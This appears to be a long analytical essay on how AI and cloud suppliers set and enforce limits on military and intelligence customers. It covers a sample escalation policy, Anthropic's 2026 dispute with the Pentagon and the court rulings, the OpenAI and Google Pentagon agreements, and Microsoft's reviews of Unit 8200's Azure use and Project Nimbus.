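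### A model escalation policy

The following policy is an untested example. It suits a supplier with a few hundred employees, and the time limits are guesses that a real company would have to adjust.

1. Trigger: Staff must report any request or use that could foreseeably affect someone's pay, job, freedom, health or legal rights, or that seems to conflict with a published principle. They may report anything else they think is wrong.
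2. Owner: A named member of the review team owns each case. The owner can pause the sale or feature until there is a written decision.
3. Deadline: The owner replies to the person who reported the case within two working days. A panel decides within ten working days of the report and may extend this once, by ten more. If it still hasn't decided, the company doesn't go ahead.
4. Who can refuse: The panel has five members, and approval needs three votes. Nobody whose pay depends on the deal may vote. Any employee may also decline to work on an approved request on moral grounds, without penalty.
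5. Record: The panel writes down the approved use, the facts it relied on, its conditions, and each member's vote and reasons. All staff can read the record, without the customer's name if the contract requires that.
6. Appeal: The person who reported the case and the team that wants the sale may each appeal once, within five working days, because of new facts or an overlooked principle. The chief executive answers in writing within ten more, and the directors get a copy. Nobody else can reverse the panel.
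7. Change of use: An approval covers only the recorded use. When anyone at the company learns of a different one that meets the trigger, the owner reopens the case and pauses new sales for that use.

In the scheduling case, the salesperson would report the agent before the first sale, because the jobs it assigns could foreseeably affect people's pay. The panel would probably approve the agent for scheduling only, and could require customers to tell the supplier before using its recommendations to judge workers.

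When the engineer noticed that some workers were getting more jobs than others, she would file a report and get an answer within two days. The panel might reasonably keep the more efficient algorithm for now and have her team measure the gap every month. If she thought this was wrong, she could appeal. Either way, her proposed fix and the panel's reasons for rejecting it would be on record.

The policy would matter most when the supplier learned that customers were using the recommendations to measure performance. The approval would no longer cover their use. The owner would pause new sales for that use, and the panwould review the engineer's fix again, knowing that the assignments could now get someone fired. If the product team appealed, the chief executive would have to decide in writing, and the directors would see the decision.

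Once the supplier found out which workers the agent favoured, the owner would also have to consult lawyers. The press coverage would not trigger anything new, because the panel would already have the facts by then.

This policy has drawbacks. A case that used every extension and appeal would take 35 working days, or seven weeks, and a rival could win customers in the meantime. The policy also leaves the panel to judge how much efficiency to give up for a fairer schedule, and two conscientious panels might disagree. A chief executive determined to keep selling could still overrule the panel, though doing so would leave a record. The most important step, the review after a change of use, happens only if somebody at the supplier finds out what its customers are doing.

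## Whether a company's limits hold against a powerful customer

A supplier that turns away a small customer usually loses one sale, but the US government can do more damage because it can also tell its other suppliers to stop using the company's products. It did this to Anthropic in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for everything the law allows. OpenAI and Google faced much the same demand within a few months and accepted it, though on different terms. These three decisions are a good test of *red lines*, which are uses that a company says it will not support whatever the price or the customer.

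### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These two limits caused no trouble for a long time. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

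That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for each limit. He wrote that domestic mass surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", even where it is still legal. He thought autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, which would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but it had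 not accepted. The weapons limit could therefore disappear as models improve, though the same improvements would add to his worry about surveillance.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, noted that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, DW reports. He called the demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had never held up its use of Claude.

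### From ultimatum to blacklisting

On 24 February, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never claim a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and everyone who worked with the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

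Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Pentagon sent new wording shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

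On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

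Michael made the formal case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, that the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to Claude's use in the operation.

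An army can reasonably worry about software that might stop working during a battle, but Michael's conduct makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The case in California concerned the narrower law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, that the government had punished it for its speech, and that the company should have had a hearing first.

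Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and it based this largely on the company's public criticism. Lin struck down the designation and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

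On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. The case concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal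 of an essential contract term, not its opinions on AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She wrote that the law was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement ...". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

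Her warning seems right to me as a matter of incentives, whatever the correct reading of the statute.

The "trapped in amber" argument applies to every AI company, because they all train new versions of their models. Anthropic differed from the others in that it had refused a term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, likewise argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

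The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That argument would justify ending Anthropic's contract, but it would hardly justify stopping other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

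On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested a narrower law (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

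The label under the 2018 law stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies. Anthropic's limits have held in the sense that it never agreed to drop them, but they do not restrain the Pentagon, which can use other companies' models.

### OpenAI's agreement

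OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two match Anthropic's two limits. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept.

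OpenAI said the military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it too. The company had stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, so it asked the government to offer every company the same terms and try to settle with Anthropic. It told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

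Whether the contract secures the red lines depends on a few phrases. The Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't forbid using the models to direct it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change wouldn't loosen it. The published text cites a Pentagon directive by date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. Trump has since told Hegseth to update that directive.

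The surveillance clause was weak at first because it prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and a government lawyer could describe almost any programme as constrained. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with data bought from commercial brokers. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the models.

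This closes much of the gap Amodei had complained about, since his example was commercially bought data. The word "intentionally" leaves the rest open. If analysts searched purchased phone locations for a foreign spy, and the model also built profiles of thousands of Americans who happened to be nearby, the analysts could say they never meant to monitor those people. Anthropic had raised this problem in the negotiations, warning that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

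OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract wording. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps and updates its own safety filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud could in principle choose targets and send them over a network, and OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch it. Still, OpenAI had a point in criticising rivals for relying on usage policies, since Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude.

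OpenAI's control over its filters also makes the case against Anthropic look odd. Michael feared a supplier that could change a model's guardrails, yet the Pentagon then signed with OpenAI, which had expressly kept the power to do so. The government could reply that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted the government's rule on lawful use. But that would mean the Pentagon was more worried about what Anthropic believed than about what it could technically do.

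The agreement caused protests inside OpenAI, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Nolan reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The pressure probably helped produce the new surveillance wording. If so, this is one of the few cases where critics improved a military contract after a company had signed it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

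### Google's agreement

Google had made the most promises about military AI, and the earliest. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the agreement to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's first AI principles excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

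On 4 February 2025 Hassabis, by then the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing new principles that dropped both exclusions. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, which is what he told staff in 2026. But a promise to weigh a weapons contract is much weaker than a promise to refuse it, and Turner was right to point out the discrepancy to colleagues.

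Google signed its classified Pentagon deal in April 2026, within days of the letter from more than 600 staff. The contract includes the "any lawful purpose" term and limits that experts consider unenforceable. Turner wrote at the time that Google had also affirmed in the contract that it could not veto uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

The term on filters is the most troubling. Suppose Gemini declines to compile files on a list of protesters, and government lawyers consider the task lawful. On Bullock's reading of the contract, Google would have to remove whatever made the model decline. Its engineers would then be adapting a general-purpose tool for a use it isn't intended for under Google's own contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, considered Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

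Google has explained its position less fully than the other two companies. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and Hassabis told them that it needed to work with governments. Nolan suggests that Google could also argue that its rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing could bring legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience had shown that those risks were real.

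### Who decided, and what staff heard

Anthropic's decision is the easiest to trace. Amodei negotiated, announced the refusal under his own name and gave his reasons. He reportedly also sent staff a memo on 27 February, which the news site The Information later published. In it he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and argued that the government disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and keeping its red lines. Neither his public statement nor the California court's summary of the facts mentions a vote by directors or consultation with staff.

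OpenAI's account is written in the company's name and doesn't identify who approved the deal. Altman's apology suggests that he accepted responsibility for the deal, but it doesn't show who took part in the decision. The account also doesn't mention the board or what employees knew before the announcement.

Google's staff learned the least about their company's agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo about military partnerships didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and Turner writes that Google never announced it internally. Neither of them says who gave the final approval or whether any review body or board examined the contract. The only internal review Turner describes is of his own proposal, by relatively junior policy staff.

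| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "any lawful use" | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibited on a mass scale | Prohibited if intentional | "Should not be used for" it on a mass scale |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
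| Control of safety filters | Cannot change a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Runs and updates its own | Reportedly must modify them on request |
| Who answered for the decision | Amodei | Altman, in a later apology | Nobody by name |
| Part played by directors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What staff heard | A public refusal, then a memo | A public announcement; earlier notice not stated | A memo that didn't explicitly acknowledge the deal |
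| What followed | Blacklisting and lawsuits | Protests, a boycott and new wording | A protest letter and resignations |

Amodei refused the Pentagon openly and in his own name, so people can hold him responsible, whether they admire the refusal or think it endangered soldiers. But his openness doesn't show that Anthropic has better procedures, since he could perhaps have accepted the Pentagon's terms in the same way.

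### Red lines or case-by-case judgement

A company that has chosen its red lines in advance knows which restrictions it can give up. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations with the Pentagon and kept the two it thought mattered most. Its staff and the Pentagon both knew which limits it would keep. A company that judged each use as it came up would have had to argue about dozens of examples under the same deadline, with no obvious point at which to stop conceding.

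People can disagree about what the words in a red line mean. Fortune noted that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the same two red lines within days of each other but reached opposite decisions about the same contract term. An employee who wants to know whether a red line will hold therefore needs to check how the contract defines the forbidden use, who decides whether the military has crossed the line, and what the supplier may do if it has.

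Case-by-case judgement worked well when Microsoft considered face recognition for the police, because reviewers could question the customer before anyone had signed, but it works badly in the middle of a military operation. Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role", based on his disputed claim that the company had told him to phone for exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage terms. If Michael's account is accurate, though, Anthropic's offer was meant to make its limits more flexible but made them look more like a veto. The executive's question about the Maduro raid also made them look that way, although Anthropic did nothing to stop its technology being used in the raid.

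Amodei seems to have understood the danger of judging a military customer's missions case by case. In his refusal he stressed that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A military customer can plan around a fixed prohibition, but not if its supplier might object to any given mission.

A company could combine the two methods by setting a few red lines in the contract, reviewing each new kind of customer or use before agreeing to it, and then leaving decisions about individual missions to the military. OpenAI's rule that intelligence agencies need a new agreement works this way, because it requires OpenAI to make a new decision about a whole class of users, but nobody has to call the company during an operation. The rule will only be a safeguard if OpenAI is willing to refuse an agency that asks for an agreement.

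### Principles that leaders can rewrite

Google's leaders removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its principles almost a year before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into Pentagon contracts, so Google could agree to those terms without breaking a published rule. The change drew criticism in 2025, but it was probably easier to defend than breaking the old principles for a particular army would have been.

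Some companies might promise to wait six months before a change to their principles takes effect. This would stop a leader from rewriting a rule to sign a deal already under negotiation. The wait wouldn't have helped at Google, where more than a year passed between the change and the contract. A stronger rule would require consent from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, such as an outside board.

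DeepMind's 2014 agreement was part of a contract between Google and DeepMind's founders. That makes it look stronger than a published principle, but a contract is of little use to anyone else if the parties stop insisting on it. The 2018 pledge had no enforcement. Turner argues that its signers at Google should have explained how they could keep the pledge while staying at the company, admitted that they no longer held to it, or resigned. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because well-meaning people don't reliably keep their commitments under pressure.

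Anthropic's case supports him only in part. Its limits were in its contracts, so the Pentagon couldn't remove them without the company's agreement. That made them stronger than a principle on a website. But Anthropic's leaders could have agreed to remove them at any time, as they did for most of the other restrictions, so the limits still depended on Amodei's decision.

### Other differences between the companies

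Anthropic and Google differed in many ways besides governance, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic's governance was good and Google's was bad. Anthropic is a privately held public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit. Google belongs to Alphabet, a much larger listed company that sells cloud services to several parts of the government. A blacklisting could therefore have threatened far more of Google's products, though Google could also have survived a larger loss.

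Refusing the government could cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the label. But Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and it told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It might also have lost staff and customers if it had given in.

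The three decisions were also connected. OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was looking for an alternative to Anthropic, which may have helped it get better terms. Google signed two months later, after it had seen how refusing could hurt a company and after its rivals had accepted.

Comparing two of Google's decisions avoids some of these problems, because Sundar Pichai ran the company both when it gave up Project Maven and when it signed the 2026 agreement. Between those decisions, Google rewrote its principles, its staff lost influence, its rivals accepted military terms, and the government began to punish companies that refused. Any of these changes could have affected the result. The rewritten principles can't be the whole explanation, since Google decided to leave Maven before it had published any.

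## Whether a supplier can answer for use after the sale

A contractual limit restrains a customer only if the supplier can find out when the customer breaks it. Reviewers who approve a sale rely on what the customer says it will do, and an intelligence agency may say very little. Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, the Israeli army's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, is an unusually well-documented example. The company investigated its dealings with the Israeli military twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions.

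### What Unit 8200 wanted

In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area inside Azure, the company's cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Israeli sources told the magazine that the aim was to store "a million calls an hour" made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

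Microsoft disputes this history. It told the magazine that the unit wanted to test security protections that banks and retailers also use, that Nadella attended the meeting for ten minutes, and that the company never knew about any surveillance of civilians. If Microsoft's account is right, a reviewer in 2021 would have seen a request for secure storage, which looks much less alarming than one for face recognition. But the customer was a spy agency that, according to leaked documents, told Microsoft it might move up to 70% of its data to Azure. A reviewer could at least have asked what the data was. One intelligence source said the unit wasn't supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what it was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

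### Two inquiries

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm it didn't name. In May Microsoft said it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

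On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published their story about the calls. They had spoken to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July the company held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

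Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith did not name the unit in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so the investigators listened to no calls and examined only the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. A cloud company has to measure what it bills for, so it generally knows how much storage an account uses, in which region, and which AI services it runs. Emails can show what engineers thought a project was for. The review confirmed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands,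 but storage figures alone can't show whether the stored data is phone calls or satellite pictures.

### Why the second inquiry found more

The second inquiry had a much more precise allegation to check, that one unit was storing intercepted calls. The first mainly examined whether Microsoft's technology had helped to target or harm people. That difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because in May Microsoft had also cleared the ministry of breaking Microsoft's terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

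Smith explained that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing in support of a shareholder proposal, replies that the Guardian also relied on Microsoft's own documents, which the company could have read during its first inquiry. Both can be true, since an intelligence officer could tell reporters what was in the files and a Microsoft document could show where to look. But Microsoft had more power to prevent the failure that the briefing identifies. The company hasn't published the first inquiry's methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators overlooked the documents, never asked for them, or trusted employees who kept quiet.

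Staff protests helped to bring about the first inquiry, since Microsoft gave employees' concerns as one of its reasons. Microsoft also fired two workers over an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians, and two more who interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025, according to Halverson's *Microsoft launches formal review into Gaza surveillance claims*. But the protesters couldn't show what Unit 8200 was storing. People who gave reporters documents or interviews supplied that evidence, and Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the story appeared. Smith thanked the Guardian in his message to staff, and that November Microsoft opened the Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report such concerns internally.

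### Whether the action was too narrow

Hossam Nasr, a fired employee who organises the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit". AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would keep the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision would not damage the army's operations.

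Human rights groups wanted a wider inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter in which they asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. The shareholders' briefing says the second review seems not to have covered the allegation that the army used the stored calls in military operations. Three intelligence sources had told +972 Magazine that the army used the calls to plan airstrikes.

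Microsoft can fairly defend its narrow suspension by saying that it suspended the services it had evidence about, but that doesn't justify an equally narrow inquiry. Microsoft had told the public in May that it had found no evidence of harm, and the August reports gave it reason to recheck that finding. Covington finished its work after September without changing its factual findings, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

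Microsoft's Israel chief left in the spring of 2026. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the departure as a sign that someone could lose their job for breaking the company's commitments, but complained that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection" between the departure and the investigation. If Microsoft did hold an executive responsible, its other executives would learn more if it gave the reason.

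### Human rights checks before a contract

*Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (The National, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the inquiry was over. Microsoft was then still working on the stronger pre-contract checks that Smith had promised, starting with national security work. Microsoft says a team is looking for ways to apply the checks efficiently and make them more effective, but it hasn't published the new procedure.

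Microsoft had received similar advice before. In 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag assessed the company's sales to US police and immigration agencies. According to the shareholders' briefing, Foley Hoag found that Microsoft's teams "do not typically follow a formal set of processes" to identify human rights risks, and recommended that the company consider assessing its military contracts too. Microsoft hasn't publicly confirmed that it did. Such an assessment might have covered Unit 8200 two years before the Guardian did, though the assessors would have faced the same secrecy about what was in the files.

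### Project Nimbus

A company can carry out a thorough check and still sign, as Google did. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. Microsoft's bid faltered because the company wouldn't accept all of Israel's demands, according to a Guardian report that GeekWire cites.

Those demands included that the suppliers give up the power to do what Microsoft later did to Unit 8200. DatacenterDynamics' *Israel government says AWS and Google can't boycott Nimbus project* reports that a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said in May 2021 that the suppliers could not shut down their services or deny them to particular agencies. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes a +972 Magazine investigation, reports that leaked documents confirm this. Google and Amazon may not restrict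 Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did.

Google's own staff and advisers had seen the problem before the company bid. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report which warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. Customers could use the services for anything that didn't break the law that applied to them. Google had also hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, which gave three main pieces of advice:

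- Withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers.
- Write Google's AI principles into the contract, which at the time ruled out weapons and some surveillance.
- Check afterwards that customers were using the services as intended.

Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel, and the Israeli government didn't add the principles to the contract, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Money may help to explain why, since the defence ministry, the customer that most worried Google's advisers, was also the largest. Google expected about $525 million from it by 2028 and $208 million from the rest of the central government.

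The reports conflict on whether Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. In documents that The New York Times saw, Israel said that Google could. The leaked documents behind the +972 investigation, which include a final version of the contract, indicate that it could not, as does the finance ministry lawyer's public statement. The evidence that it could not is probably stronger. It's possible that Google has a formal right to suspend customers but that other clauses make it useless. One internal report warned that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be resolved in Israel's favour.

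Google's public reply has hardly changed. The company says that Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and that the contract isn't for sensitive or classified military work. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, gave staff much the same assurance in October 2024. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that the Israeli contract documents refer to "adjusted" terms that replace the standard ones. Israel keeps the adjusted terms confidential, and Google declined to discuss them, so staff had no way to check what Walker told them.

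After Microsoft disabled its services, Unit 8200 planned to move the calls to Amazon, intelligence sources told the Guardian. Amazon had reportedly given up the power to suspend service that Microsoft had kept and used. The suspension helps Palestinians less because Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere, but Microsoft at least stopped contributing to the surveillance.

Reviewers could learn from Nimbus to also ask, before a sale, how the company would find out about misuse and whether it could then stop it. If the company could do neither, reviewers should assess the worst use the customer could plausibly make of the product under the contract, as well as the use the customer describes, and approve the sale only if the company would accept both.

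### Networks the supplier can't see

Covington could trace Unit 8200's storage because Microsoft ran the servers. When a customer runs the software on its own machines, the usage records stay on those machines. Microsoft acknowledged in its May statement that it can't see how customers use its products on their own servers, and that its reviews didn't cover the cloud services other companies run for the Israeli government.

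It is even harder for a supplier to answer for use on a classified network cut off from the internet. The supplier doesn't see what soldiers ask a model or how many questions they ask. It may not even learn that the customer has given the model to a new unit. If the Pentagon broke a limit in an "any lawful purpose" agreement, the supplier might therefore learn of it only from the news.

Some employees may know more than the company does. Under Nimbus, Google was to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. A team member who saw a serious abuse might have to break secrecy rules to tell the company. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages clearances in some countries outside the US and has promised employees clearer guidance.

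OpenAI's staff with security clearances, who work alongside the US military, may also see more than their colleagues. But they can act on what they see only if someone with the authority to suspend the service is allowed to hear about it. A supplier could insist that at least one executive with that authority has a clearance. However, the government grants clearances, so the customer would help choose who monitors it.

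### The tools and their weaknesses

An *acceptable use policy* gives a supplier grounds to object, but it may not cover the use that people fear. An internal Google report described a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate the policy that applied to Nimbus, because the policy seemed to be aimed mainly at things like computer viruses and sexual imagery. Google could therefore truthfully say that Israel had agreed to the policy, even though the policy did little to protect Palestinians.

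Under *limited access*, a customer needs approval before it can use a product. Microsoft requires this for face recognition, but Unit 8200 reportedly stored its calls with an ordinary cloud service. Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, signed up for Azure in 2018 through a self-service portal, according to the shareholders' briefing. Limited access covers products that look dangerous, so it doesn't stop a dangerous customer from buying an ordinary one.

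*Audit rights* would let the supplier, or somebody it appoints, inspect how the customer uses a system. The supplier could then learn what it can't tell from billing records. But few armies would let a foreign company look through their intelligence files, and hospitals also have good reasons to refuse. The supplier could also misuse its access to customers' files. An independent auditor who answered only one agreed question, such as whether a database contains civilians' calls, would intrude less, but the customer could still hide a second database.

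*Usage records* are much less intrusive, and Microsoft already had them. AP's February report drew on internal company data that showed the surge in Israeli military use after October 2023. A company could set a threshold for sudden rises in a high-risk customer's use of storage or translation, and ask the customer about any rise that exceeds it. But an army at war uses more computing for everything, including payroll and logistics, so a surge doesn't prove misuse, and the customer may decline to explain it.

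*Suspension* is the strongest tool because it can immediately stop the use of a supplier's own cloud. It can also harm innocent people who depend on the same service. Microsoft limited this risk by disabling only specified subscriptions, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been proper. Suspension fails if the contract forbids it, the software runs on the customer's machines, or another supplier is ready to take the data.

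The remaining tool is a new review when the use changes. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, told The Intercept that if the risk of misuse grows over time, "the company needs to react accordingly". By that standard, companies should have reviewed every contract with the Israeli military when war broke out in October 2023, without waiting for evidence of abuse. Microsoft now promises periodic reviews that take account of "intervening events". Scheduled reviews don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but a war can start the week after one, so a company needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events.

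### Who should look again

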